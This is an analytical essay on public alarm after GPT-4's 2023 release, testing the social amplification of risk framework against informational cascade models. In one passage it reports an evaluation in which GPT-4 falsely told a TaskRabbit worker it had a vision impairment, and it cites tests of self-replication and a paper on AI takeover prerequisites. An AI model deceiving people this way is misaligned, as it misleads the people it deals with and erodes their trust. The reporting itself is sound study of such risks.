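# GPT-4 as a Risk Signal: The Social Amplification of Risk Framework Tested on 2023

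## The release of GPT-4 and the alarm that followed

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. The American company OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. Within eight months, tens of thousands of people had signed a letter calling for a halt to work on more powerful systems, and the heads of three leading AI companies had signed a one-sentence statement that listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a risk. In the same period, the US president issued an executive order on AI, and 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety.

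By then, GPT-4 had done little documented direct harm. People seem to have reacted mostly to what it suggested about later models. In risk research, an event's signal value is how far it suggests that a risk is new, or more serious than people had thought. The term belongs to the social amplification of risk framework, which Roger Kasperson and colleagues set out in 1988 to explain why some minor accidents alarm a whole society while some serious hazards attract little concern. GPT-4 is an odd test case because there was hardly an accident. Does the framework explain who grew more alarmed in 2023, who did not, and how institutions responded? And does it explain this better than the simpler idea that people caught their alarm from one another?

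### What OpenAI released

Before GPT-4, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot. Weights & Biases' *ChatGPT, OpenAI's Newest AI Model, Engages In Intelligent Dialogue*, a software company's news post, dates the release to 30 November 2022. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a research preview and warned that it sometimes wrote plausible-sounding but wrong answers. It ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series that OpenAI had trained further on sample conversations and human rankings of the model's replies. ChatGPT had gained 100 million users by February 2023, according to *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026), a study of how chatbots became objects of hype.

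GPT-4 succeeded GPT-3.5 and could take in images as well as text, though OpenAI at first withheld the image feature and tested it with a single partner. In its announcement, *GPT-4*, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference from GPT-3.5 "can be subtle" in casual conversation and said the improvement appears on harder tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the figures, including percentiles that compare the model with human test takers.

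| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (US lawyers' licensing exam) | 213 of 400, about 10th percentile | 298 of 400, about 90th percentile |
| LSAT (law school admission) | about 40th percentile | about 88th percentile |
| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 31st–33rd percentile | 99th–100th percentile |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 48.1% | 67.0% |
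| Graduate Record Examination, writing | about 54th percentile | about 54th percentile |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | below 5th percentile | below 5th percentile |

GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 was large but uneven. Its score on the bar exam rose from the bottom tenth of test takers to the top tenth, while its score on the GRE writing test did not improve. In a blind comparison on 5,214 prompts, human raters preferred GPT-4's answer 70.2% of the time. OpenAI ran all of these tests itself. A minority of the exam questions were in the training data, so OpenAI also scored each exam without them and reported the lower of the two scores.

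OpenAI published almost nothing about how GPT-4 was built. It withheld the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing power, the makeup of the training data and the training method, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. It did disclose that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, using small models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. If performance follows computing power along a known curve, then GPT-4 is also evidence about its successors, which gave people inclined to worry about those successors a published reason to do so. The inference is weaker than it looks, because predicting loss is not the same as predicting what a model will be able to do, and OpenAI added that some capabilities remain hard to predict.

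A separate document, OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, lists a dozen areas of risk, from invented facts and privacy to weapons and job losses, and describes how more than 50 outside experts tried to make the model misbehave. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and found it ineffective at this. In one task, a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, asked the model whether it was a robot, and it replied that it had a vision impairment. The Center did not have the final version of the model and could not train the model further for the task, so the result is only partly reassuring.

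OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT. In March 2023, only paying ChatGPT subscribers and developers whom OpenAI admitted from a waiting list could use GPT-4 under its own name. Most people who had tried the free chatbot presumably learned about the new model from someone else.

### The sequence of 2023

The main events, in order:

- 14 March: OpenAI released GPT-4, as Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, reported that afternoon.
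- 22 March: This is the printed date of the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), whose signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- 1 May: Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped lay the groundwork for current AI, announced that he had resigned from Google, according to Taylor (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*.
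- 30 May: Researchers and company heads declared in the extinction statement, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) made public, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority".
- 30 October: President Joe Biden issued the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI.
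- 1–2 November: Governments, companies and academics met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a joint declaration, as James and Suleiman (2023), in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, reported.

The pause letter is dated 22 March, but Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported it on 29 March, so most people cannot have known of it for its first week. The number of signatures is less certain than the date. Two days after the news broke, Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, claimed more than 30,000. A copy of the letter that the Future of Life Institute made on 5 May shows 27,565, and its website later showed 31,810. Because the total fell before it rose, it cannot simply record people joining; perhaps the organisers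 removed names they could not verify. A clean daily count would have been one of the few direct traces of people following one another.

The release of GPT-4 is also hard to date exactly. On the day of the release, Microsoft announced that Bing Chat, the chatbot in its search engine, had been running on GPT-4 all along, according to *OpenAI announces GPT-4, its next generation AI language model* (2023). Some people had therefore already been using GPT-4 without knowing it.

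### An alarm without an accident

The signatories of the pause letter asked what would happen if development continued, and those of the extinction statement wrote of a risk still to come. Neither document pointed to a disaster that GPT-4 had caused. The governments at Bletchley were also concerned with possible harm, and the UK government quoted their declaration as recognising a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". Seth Baum, a risk analyst, later called this arguably the first time that actual AI systems, rather than imagined ones, had made people fear that AI might take over the world. His paper *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) lists seven characteristics that a system might need for a takeover, such as skill at hacking and long-range planning, and concludes that the language models of the time appeared to fall well short.

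"Little direct harm" here means that no known catastrophe or major accident came from the release. Baum does list several problems that language models had already caused or made easier, including exploitative low-wage work to filter their output, a large environmental footprint and text that shows bias against certain groups. These problems had little to do with GPT-4 in particular, and a proper tally of harms from this one model does not seem to exist. They were also not the main concern of most of the public warnings. The puzzle is that the product mostly worked, yet a good number of well-informed people responded to its launch by talking about the end of civilisation.

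OpenAI had expected the announcement of GPT-4 to have effects of its own, apart from how people used the product. Before the release, it hired forecasters to estimate how the timing and publicity would affect "acceleration risk", its term for a race between developers that erodes safety standards. They predicted that waiting another six months and announcing the model more quietly would reduce that risk. The forecasts dealt with competitors, and only indirectly with public fear.

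### Two explanations

The framework suggests that society interprets an event as a sign, and that different groups interpret it differently. GPT-4 was information about where the technology was heading. A machine-learning researcher could compare its bar exam scores with the previous model's and extrapolate, while a person who used a chatbot to tidy up emails might have noticed only that the emails got better. Informed people also disagreed. Baum cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who held that any system more advanced than GPT-4 would pose an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, and Timnit Gebru and colleagues, critics of the industry, who held that talk of takeover distracts from harms already under way. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement, but the leaders of Meta did not. On this account, we should expect such differences, and they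 should correspond to what each group knew, whom it trusted and what it stood to lose.

The rival account depends much less on people interpreting GPT-4. In this account, people saw that others were alarmed, took this as a reason for alarm, and so added to the alarm that the next person saw. This is an informational cascade, in which people follow the apparent beliefs of others and set aside what they know themselves. In a social version, people say what those around them seem to approve of. Some of the material of 2023 seems suited to such a process, because it presents other people's alarm as a reason for alarm. In the institute's newsletter, Akhil invited readers to join Yoshua Bengio, Steve Wozniak, Elon Musk and the thousands who had already signed. The Center for AI Safety supported its statement with a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future.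 The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) reported that the statement was partly meant to highlight the rising concern among experts. This material shows how the organisers hoped to persuade people, but it is much weaker evidence of whether people were persuaded that way.

The two accounts are closer than they first sound. Someone who cannot test a language model can reasonably worry more when she hears that a founder of the field has left his job to warn about the technology, because she has learned something from an expert. Copying in the stronger sense begins when the people she listens to also had no grounds of their own for worry, or when they kept quiet about their doubts.

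Bareis offers a third reading, in which powerful speakers and an eager press inflated both the hopes and the fears. He draws on the websites of six chatbots, the public statements of 17 prominent technology figures, and New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024. He sees talk of apocalypse as part of the sales pitch. Baum finds it plausible that companies would stoke fear to make their products seem more advanced, but notes that corporations have more often played risks down to avoid regulation and damage to their reputations. Either way, hype mainly explains who raised the alarm. The other two explanations are still needed to show why some audiences took it up and others did not.

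### Why the dates cannot settle it

The order of events can't show what made people more worried, because too much happened close together. GPT-4 came out 104 days after ChatGPT. The press reported the pause letter 15 days later, Hinton's resignation followed about a month after that, and the extinction statement appeared on 30 May, six months to the day after ChatGPT's release. If a survey in June 2023 found people more worried than a survey the previous autumn had, the increase could be due to the free chatbot they had used, the better model they had read about, the experts on the news, or friends who had watched the same news.

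Both accounts also predict that people would raise the alarm in roughly the same order. If GPT-4 was a sign of danger, experts would recognize it first because they understood it best, and the public and governments would follow as the information spread. If alarm was spreading by imitation, somebody prominent would speak first and others would follow. Even a case as detailed as Hinton's does little to show which account is right. In the interviews that Taylor reports, he named GPT-4, described what it could already do, and said that he had "suddenly" changed his mind about machines overtaking people, which fits the first account. But he said this a month after more than 1,100 other people had signed the pause letter, and he also explained that he could not speak freely about safety while Google paid him. When he spoke is therefore a poor guide to when he began to worry, and the same may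 be true of many of the signatories.

Evidence with more structure than a list of dates could separate the accounts. No study seems to have applied the framework to GPT-4 as a single event, so this evidence has to come from work done for other purposes. The texts of the warnings contain the reasons their authors gave, which may not be the reasons that moved them. News coverage and online discussion record what most people could have heard. Surveys that repeat the same question can show which groups changed and by how much, and an event study, which compares forecasts, prices or searches just before and just after a dated event, can narrow the timing of a change to days. In experiments, researchers pass a message along a chain of people, or show some participants the opinions of others and hide them from the rest, which lets them observe copying directly, though only in artificial conditions.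 The actions of governments are the hardest to interpret, because a minister who had studied the system card and one who had only seen the headlines could have signed the same declaration.

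## How the framework works and what signal value means

In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) set out to explain why the usual measure of risk matched neither public judgment nor the costs of some accidents. Risk analysts in the 1980s usually multiplied the probability of an event by the harm it would do. By that measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a thousand people is no worse than the certain death of one. Most people disagree, and some accidents that killed nobody had been among the costliest in American history.

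Each discipline already had its own explanation. Psychologists looked at how individuals judge risks, anthropologists at culture, and students of technological controversies at competing interests. Renn and colleagues (1992), in a later article also called *The social amplification of risk*, pointed out that psychology can identify the features of a hazard that people respond to, such as how familiar it is, but cannot by itself explain why they attend to those features and ignore others. In 1988 the group proposed a scheme that could include all these explanations. They called it "fledgling" and did not claim to have a theory.

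### From signal to action

Kasperson and colleagues took their central metaphor from communications theory. A source sends out signals, and a transmitter receives them, strengthens some, weakens others, drops or adds a few, and passes the result on. Anyone who relays a message can therefore alter it both when taking it in and when rewording it. The paper uses "amplification" to mean weakening signals as well as strengthening them, so its title covers neglected risks too.

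A message about a risk can contain a fact (a factory emits so many milligrams of a pollutant a day), an inference (this threatens people's health), a value judgement (this is more than anyone should allow) and a symbol ("big business"). Someone passing the message on can alter any of these, and Kasperson and colleagues suspected that adding or removing symbols might be the most powerful change. Listeners also consider who sent a message, and are more likely to notice and believe one from a group of Nobel laureates than a press release from the nuclear industry.

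Amplification happens in two stages, the transfer of information and society's response. The people and organisations that transfer information are called amplification stations. Kasperson and colleagues list the scientist who assesses the risk, the institution that manages it, the news media, activist groups, opinion leaders, networks of friends and peers, and public agencies. Each member of the audience is also a station.

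Distortion can begin at the first of these stations. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency acted on ethylene dibromide, a chemical that farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. The agency concentrated on exposure through food and groundwater because the public was already anxious about both, although it knew that leaded petrol was also releasing the chemical into the air. Journalists, politicians and the public then heard about the cancer risks from food and water but not from air.

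Within a station, Kasperson and colleagues hypothesised seven steps. Imagine a woman who reads that chemicals have leaked from a waste dump near her town:

1. She filters: this story catches her eye and most of the newspaper does not.
2. She decodes the message, working out what a phrase like "off-site migration" means.
3. She draws inferences, probably with mental shortcuts, such as remembering another dump that made people ill.
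4. She attaches social values to it. Perhaps she thinks that the company had a duty to warn the town.
5. She talks to neighbours and friends, and checks her interpretation against theirs.
6. She forms an intention, either to put up with the risk or to do something about it or about whoever manages it.
7. She acts, which may mean joining a protest or ignoring the whole thing.

The fifth step makes it harder to compare the framework with the cascade models, in which people's opinions depend almost entirely on what others appear to believe. Kasperson and colleagues also accepted that other people influence how someone judges a risk, but they left open how much. To compare the two approaches, one would need to know how much of the woman's final opinion comes from the newspaper story and how much from the neighbours.

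Four attributes of information about a risk affect how strongly a society reacts. The first is volume. Kasperson and colleagues thought that heavy coverage could raise concern whether or not it was accurate, partly because reassuring stories may not cancel out frightening ones. The second is dispute among experts, which makes people doubt that anyone understands the hazard, though Kasperson and colleagues predicted more concern only where people already fear the risk. The third is dramatization, as in headlines such as "Thousands Dead!" after the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident. The fourth is symbolic connotation. For example, nuclear energy may call up mushroom clouds, and solar power a feeling of warmth.

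By 2022, the four attributes had been in the literature for 34 years. Nobody had yet examined them in depth when Ram and Webler studied disputes over American offshore wind farms for a special issue of *Risk Analysis* that year, according to the issue's introduction, *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022).

There is some evidence that the volume of coverage affects perceived risk. A review, *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*, describes how Frewer, Miles and Marsh tracked British attitudes to genetically modified food through a wave of coverage that began with worrying, unpublished research. People saw more risk and less benefit while coverage was heavy. Perceived risk fell when the coverage died down, but perceived benefit stayed low for at least a year, which a survey asking only about risk would have missed.

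The second stage is society's response, and Kasperson and colleagues proposed four pathways into it. The first is the shortcuts and values people use because nobody can study every risk. The second is social groups. Once a risk becomes an issue in a political fight, partisans harden their positions, recruit others, and interpret later news to suit their side. The third is stigma, the negative image of a place that leads people to avoid it, as happened with Love Canal, a polluted neighbourhood in New York State. The fourth is signal value.

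### Signal value

Signal value concerns whether an event suggests a new risk, or suggests that a known risk is different and more serious than people had understood. The word "signal" alone is broader. In the communications metaphor, it means any piece of information about a risk, and later researchers often use it that way. *The social amplification and attenuation of COVID-19 risk perception*, a study of tweets about masks, counts as a signal any message that affects how serious or manageable people think a risk is.

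Kasperson and colleagues compare a train wreck with a small accident in a nuclear reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory. The wreck may kill many people and cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because people know roughly how trains work and why they sometimes crash. The reactor accident may hurt nobody and still alarm a country, if people conclude that the operators do not understand or cannot control their system and that worse accidents may follow.

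The paper contains a short table of events with potentially high signal value and the message that each might convey. In substance it reads:

| Event | What people may take it to mean |
|---|---|
| A report that chlorofluorocarbons, a class of industrial gases, are depleting the ozone layer | A new and possibly catastrophic risk has emerged |
| Regulators or company officials resign on grounds of conscience | The managers are hiding the risks and cannot be trusted |
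| News that contamination has spread beyond a hazardous waste site | The managers are not in control |
| Scientists dispute whether an epidemiological study is valid | The experts do not understand the hazard |
| Regulators say that a contaminant in the water poses a very low risk compared with other risks | The managers do not care about those who will be harmed, and do not understand long-term cumulative effects |

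None of the five events is an accident with casualties, and the last is an attempt at reassurance. Four of the messages are about the people in charge, and only the ozone report is mainly about the hazard itself. The list includes a resignation, which is relevant to Hinton's departure from Google, discussed later. The table shows what people may infer from these events, but Kasperson and colleagues do not report asking anyone whether they did.

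The idea of signal value is a few years older than the framework. Some analysts had proposed calculating the social cost of a fatal accident by raising the number of deaths, *N*, to a power, α, usually greater than 1. With α = 1.5, one accident that kills 100 people has a social cost of 1,000 units, while 100 accidents that kill one person each have a total social cost of 100 units. This captures the intuition that a single disaster is worse than the same number of deaths spread out. *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, a 1984 paper, argued that no function of the death toll could adequately measure social cost, in part because accidents are also signals of future trouble. Whatever the value of α, the formula assigns zero social cost to an accident that kills no one, even if it causes a national crisis.

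For signal value, Kasperson and colleagues cite *Perception of risk* (1987) by the psychologist Paul Slovic, one of their co-authors. Slovic and others had asked lay people to rate hazards on many characteristics, and the ratings varied mainly along two dimensions. Dread is how catastrophic and uncontrollable a hazard seems, and unknown risk is how new and poorly understood it seems. People see an accident as most informative about the future when the hazard rates high on both, as nuclear power did. They learn little from another train wreck because trains rate low on both.

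Unlike the dimensions, the definition involves a comparison, so an event's signal value must depend on what people believed before it. The same accident should shock someone who thought reactors were safe and hardly surprise someone who had protested against them for years. Kasperson and colleagues do not say this explicitly, but it may be the framework's most useful implication for a case like GPT-4. It suggests looking for the groups whose expectations changed, which may not be the groups that were most worried to begin with.

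### Three Mile Island and radon

The paper's main example of amplification is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. According to Kasperson and colleagues, the radioactivity it released was unlikely to kill anyone. News coverage was nonetheless enormous. During the accident, dramatic reports circulated that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode within two days and blow the top off. Few people understood nuclear power, and many associated it with bombs.

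Kasperson and colleagues compare the consequences to ripples from a stone dropped into a pond. The first ring reaches the direct victims or the first people to hear, the second reaches the company or agency responsible, and later rings reach the rest of the industry and then other industries. The Three Mile Island accident devastated the company that owned the plant. Regulators tightened the rules for nuclear power, reactors around the world operated less, and public opposition grew. Kasperson and colleagues speculated that the accident may also have made people more wary of chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering.

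At each ring, people also react to the consequences of the previous one, and their reactions can change the physical danger. After the accident, nuclear plants worldwide shut down and restarted more often for safety checks. Shutting down and restarting are the riskiest parts of running a reactor, so the checks may have added to the risk they were meant to reduce.

Ripple effects occur with ordinary consumer products as well as nuclear power. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of its Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French producers were at first delighted, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, then fell by more than 25 percent. After someone poisoned capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, shareholders of its maker, Johnson & Johnson, lost an estimated $2.11 billion, and shareholders of other makers of non-prescription drugs lost about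 $4.06 billion. The Tylenol figures come from an earlier study cited in *Incorporating Structural Models Into Research on the Social Amplification of Risk* (Burns, Slovic and colleagues, 1993).

Evidence that fear of one technology spreads to another came much later. In British workshops on removing carbon dioxide from the air, Cox and colleagues found that participants reasoned from the country's dispute over fracking, a way of extracting gas from rock. Kasperson and colleagues summarise the recurring theme as "But they told us it was safe". The participants applied what they had learned about officials and experts to an unrelated technology.

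Indoor radon is the standard example of attenuation. Radon is a naturally occurring radioactive gas that collects in houses and causes lung cancer. One news item that Burns and colleagues collected put the toll at 5,000 to 20,000 deaths a year in the United States and described tests suggesting that harmful levels might reach well beyond the known problem area. New York State's health commissioner spoke of a "very significant public health threat". Yet in 1988 Kasperson and colleagues listed radon, alongside smoking and driving without a seat belt, as a serious and well-documented risk in which the public took relatively little interest.

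One can see why, using the framework's own parts. Radon produces no explosion and no recognisable victim on a particular day. It comes out of the ground, so there is no company to distrust. The place it contaminates is one's own home, which most people would prefer not to think of as dangerous. This explanation is mine to the extent that the 1988 paper gives the example without analysing it, so readers should

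 treat it as a conjecture. The news about radon also seems to fit the definition of a high-signal event rather well, since it suggested that a known risk was more serious than people had understood. If so, an event can carry the right message and still fail to alarm many people, and signal value alone does not tell us when that will happen.

### An early test

Burns and colleagues tried to measure all this. They chose 108 events from the *New York Times* index, nearly all in North America between 1976 and 1987, including vaccine injuries, plane crashes and chemical leaks. Three scientists rated the physical consequences of each event. The researchers counted follow-up news stories in a database. Students at the University of Oregon read a very short version of each story, then rated how worried they were and what they would be willing to do about the risk. A panel of 12 experts judged each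 event's political and economic impact.

Burns and colleagues measured what they called the risk signal by asking the students whether the event implied that those in charge were managing such risks badly, and how far other people were at risk from similar events in future. They then fitted a statistical model of how the variables affect one another, and repeated the exercise with new students and a new panel. In the table, a coefficient of 0.50 means that an event one standard deviation above average on the first variable tends to be half a standard deviation above average on the second, with the model's other variables held constant.

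| Link in the model | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived mismanagement → public response | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Perceived future risk → public response | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Scale of the event (people and area exposed) → public response | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Public response → impact on society | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Media coverage → impact on society | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Casualties → impact on society, directly | 0.08 | 0.25 |

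In the first sample, scale and the two signal variables explained 71 percent of the variation in public response. Casualties explained almost none of it, and their correlation with worry was −0.04. Students would do little about a van and pickup truck collision that killed five people, but a good deal about ethylene dibromide in pancake mix, the same chemical whose airborne route the Environmental Protection Agency had passed over.

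Burns and colleagues concluded that perceived mismanagement affects an event's impact on society more than casualties do. In the first sample, the direct and indirect links add up to 0.23 for mismanagement and 0.17 for casualties. In the second sample, they add up to about 0.30 for each, so I would not rely on the ranking.

 The safer conclusion is that opinions of the managers matter about as much as deaths do.

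Even that rests on limited data. Most of the events killed few people or none (the average casualty score was 1.71 on a scale that starts at 1), and so little variation makes a correlation hard to detect. The same students supplied both the signal ratings and the measures of response, and a student who has just rated an event as badly managed may feel obliged to say she is worried. The researchers measured intentions, not behaviour. They also could not test whether media coverage changes people's perceptions, because many of the students knew the events only from the survey.

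By definition, a high-signal event makes a risk look worse than it did before, but the students reported only how bad the risk looked afterwards. Someone who had always thought waste dumps were dangerous would give a leaking dump a high score without having learned anything from the leak. Measuring signal value properly requires asking the same question before and after the event.

### Which publics amplify

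A public, in this literature, is a group whose members share information sources, interests or values that bear on a risk. The 1988 paper refers to "varying responses among different publics" but does not list which publics will amplify a risk and which will attenuate it. It does describe a few conditions under which responses should differ. People without direct experience of a hazard depend on the media and on other people, so the flow of information should affect them more. People who already fear a risk should become more worried when experts disagree. Friends and colleagues tend to share a general outlook, so separate social networks should develop different levels of concern. This applies to experts too, because they also have cultural biases in their choice of theories and data.

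According to Kasperson and colleagues, direct experience of a hazard can reassure people, as driving a car does, or alarm them, as living through a flood does. A dramatic accident makes a hazard easier to imagine, but experience can also teach people how large a danger is and how to avoid it. Kasperson and colleagues called for research on when each happens. This is a large gap in any application to 2023, because millions of people used a chatbot that year and the framework gives no firm reason to expect that doing so either calmed or frightened them.

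Later researchers filled in some of the conditions. By 2022 Kasperson and colleagues were treating trust as central, and noted that distrust of experts can either heighten or reduce perceived risk. Cantor and colleagues applied the framework to the American opioid crisis. They found that it helped them describe the muted public reaction before 2011, but that it gives too little weight to economic incentives as a cause of attenuation. Schweizer and colleagues argued that people discount risks that spread through whole systems because those risks seem distant and ambiguous, and because people do not trust the science. Gender and race feature in much survey research on risk, but neither the 1988 paper nor the 2022 restatement includes them in its account. If women and men differ in how much they worry about AI, the original framework can accommodate the difference but did not predict it.

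### Objections

A long-standing objection to the framework is that the word "amplification" seems to imply an original signal of the correct strength. Kasperson and colleagues wrote in 1988 that there is no "true" risk that society then distorts. But they began by asking why risks that experts consider minor cause major reactions, which treats the experts' estimate as the baseline. The anthropologist Steve Rayner objected that the framework therefore favours the experts. The James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research organisation, framed the problem in a post as "Louder or Riskier?", meaning that it is unclear whether the coverage has grown out of proportion or the risk itself has grown.

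The 1988 paper contains part of an answer. A technical estimate leaves out consequences such as lost trust and damage to an industry, and a strong public reaction can correct the omission. Busby and Duckett went further and proposed to study how people come to see one another's reactions as exaggerated or complacent, without deciding who is right. That works as a research programme, but it means giving up the original puzzle. When experts disagree as widely as they did over GPT-4, a more modest approach is to compare a group's concern with its own earlier concern, which doesn't require a correct level of concern.

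Bearth and Siegrist (2022), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, question the framework's normative approach to trust, in which public distrust looks like a deficit that someone should repair. The criticism seems fair of some risk communication, but less so of the 1988 text, which accepts that people have legitimate concerns that technical analysis leaves out. The table of signals does not imply that the messages are false, and managers sometimes do conceal risks. Kasperson and colleagues included the article in their special issue, and also criticised officials who think the remedy is to teach the public to reason like experts.

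The most damaging objection is that the framework can fit any outcome. If the public is alarmed, the stations amplified the risk, and if it is not, they attenuated it. Direct experience, trust and social networks can each amplify or attenuate a risk. Kasperson and colleagues reply in the 2022 restatement that the framework is "a conceptual framework and not a theory", that it need not make predictions to be useful, and that researchers can use it to find hypotheses to test. Cantor and colleagues had a similar experience with opioids. The framework helped them organise the history, but they could not use it to judge whether society's response had been appropriate.

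This reply concedes a good deal, because a scheme for organising evidence does not compete with rival explanations and so cannot be better than them. The restatement also shortens the list of steps from seven to five. Checking interpretations with peers is no longer a separate step, although peer networks remain on the list of stations. Social media make that step harder to isolate, since software now selects much of what people see of one another's opinions, and Kasperson and colleagues wonder whether such amplification is still social.

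However, particular claims drawn from the framework can be proven false. Burns and colleagues could have found that casualties drove public response and that what people thought of the managers made no difference. Signal value implies that people who learned more from an event should change their minds more than people who learned less, even if both groups heard the same amount of alarm from others. A survey or experiment could disprove this.

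## How cascade models work and where the predictions differ

The rival idea, that people become alarmed because others are, can also be stated precisely enough to test. Economists have a model of copying that takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

### Copying by people who reason well

The standard cascade model comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). In it, people choose one after another whether to adopt some behaviour, such as planting a new crop. The model also applies to alarm if the behaviour is signing a petition.

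Suppose a factory has opened beside a town and, before anyone has any evidence, is as likely to be dangerous as safe. Each resident has a little private information, perhaps from a cousin who works there, that is right 70 percent of the time. The residents decide one at a time whether to sign a petition against the factory. Each wants to sign if the factory is more likely dangerous than safe, and to refuse otherwise. Each can see whether earlier residents signed, but not why.

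Now let the factory in fact be dangerous.

1. The first resident has only her own information, so she signs with probability 0.7.
2. The second resident can work out from her choice what her information was. If his own agrees with it, he does the same as she did. If his own disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel, and he tosses a coin.
3. The third resident looks at both choices. If they match, she copies them, whatever her own information. If they differ, they tell her nothing, and she is in the same position as the first resident.

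The chance that the first two both sign is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595, which starts a correct cascade. The chance that both refuse is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195, which starts a wrong one. With the remaining probability of 0.21, one signs, the other refuses, and the process begins again. For any accuracy *p*, the three probabilities are *p*(1 + *p*)/2, (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2 and *p*(1 − *p*).

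The third resident signs even if her own information suggests that the factory is safe. The first signature is evidence of danger as strong as her own evidence of safety, so the two cancel out. The second signature is weaker evidence of danger, because the second resident might have tossed a coin, but it leaves her about 57 percent sure that the factory is dangerous. The fourth resident knows that she would have signed whatever her information, so he learns nothing from her signature and is in the same position she was. The same is true of every later resident. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade.

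After ten residents, the chance that no cascade has started is about 0.04 percent. Of the cascades that start, about three quarters are correct (0.595 out of 0.79) and the rest are wrong. A resident who ignored everyone else would be right 70 percent of the time, and a cascade raises that to only about 75 percent. If 25 residents pooled their information and went with the majority, they would be right about 98 percent of the time.

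The residents make the best use of what they can see, but they see one another's choices without the reasons behind them. If they could also share their evidence, even a resident who signed against her own evidence would add it to what the others know, and enough contrary reports would change residents' minds. The model fits 2023 only partly, because the people who raised the alarm about AI usually explained their reasons, sometimes at great length. Someone who read the pause letter saw those arguments, while someone who saw only a headline about a thousand signatories was in roughly the position of the third resident.

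### Why a modest disclosure can break a cascade

Even if a million people join a cascade, their choices reflect only the information of the few who chose before it began. A public report can therefore break the cascade, even if the report is less reliable than one resident's private information.

Suppose that after a thousand signatures, an inspector who is right 65 percent of the time announces that the factory is safe. Before the announcement, an outsider who understood how the cascade formed would put the chance of danger at 75 percent. The announcement lowers this to 62 percent. A resident whose own information points to safety now puts the chance at 41 percent and refuses to sign, while one whose information points to danger puts it at 79 percent and signs. Residents are again acting on their own information, so later residents can learn from their choices. In this example, any contrary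 report that is right more than about 57 percent of the time would have this effect.

The inspector only restarts the process, which may well end in mass signing again, but repeated disclosures make a correct cascade more likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that if each person's private information is right 75 percent of the time and there are no public reports, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade with probability 0.81. An average of one report per thousand people raises this to 0.86, and ten raise it to 0.98. They also found that a vague report before anyone has chosen can leave some people worse off, because it makes the early choices less informative to everyone who chooses later.

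They used the model to derive some possible signs of a cascade. The behaviour should vary from place to place with little relation to its merits, it should be fragile, and some people should be acting against what they privately know. One of their examples was tonsillectomy. In 1938, surgeons in some parts of England removed tonsils at half the national rate and in others at three times the national rate, and only local medical opinion seemed to account for the difference. Another example was hybrid corn in a village in New Mexico. The share of growers who planted it rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947, then fell to 3 percent within two years, after the villagers decided that it tasted worse. This example fits loosely at best, because the villagers had learned about the corn directly by eating it.

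The model also implies that a slightly better-informed first mover can make the people who follow less accurate. If the first resident's information is right 72 percent of the time and everyone else's 70 percent, the second resident should defer to her even when his own information disagrees. So should everyone after him, which leaves them all right 72 percent of the time. If her information is right only 68 percent of the time, the second resident trusts his own, and the third, who has seen two independent choices, is right about 78 percent of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues thought that the best informed would tend to go first, since they gain least by waiting, and that a well-informed person who arrives late can break a cascade. The fact that an expert spoke early is therefore not evidence against copying by those who followed.

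### Reputation and availability

People also care what their neighbours think of them, which the petition example leaves out. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) combines copying with this concern and with a finding from psychology called the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind.

In what Kuran and Sunstein call an availability cascade, worry about a risk spreads through reputation, information and repetition. For example, two people say at a meeting that a waste dump is poisoning their street. A third doubts it but agrees aloud because he doesn't want to seem callous about sick children, which is the reputational part. A fourth hears three worried neighbours, cannot tell that one of them is pretending, and becomes sincerely worried, which is the informational part. Meanwhile everyone on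 the street hears about poisoning more often, so it comes to mind more easily and seems more likely. People voice doubts less often, and those who still have them begin to wonder what they have missed.

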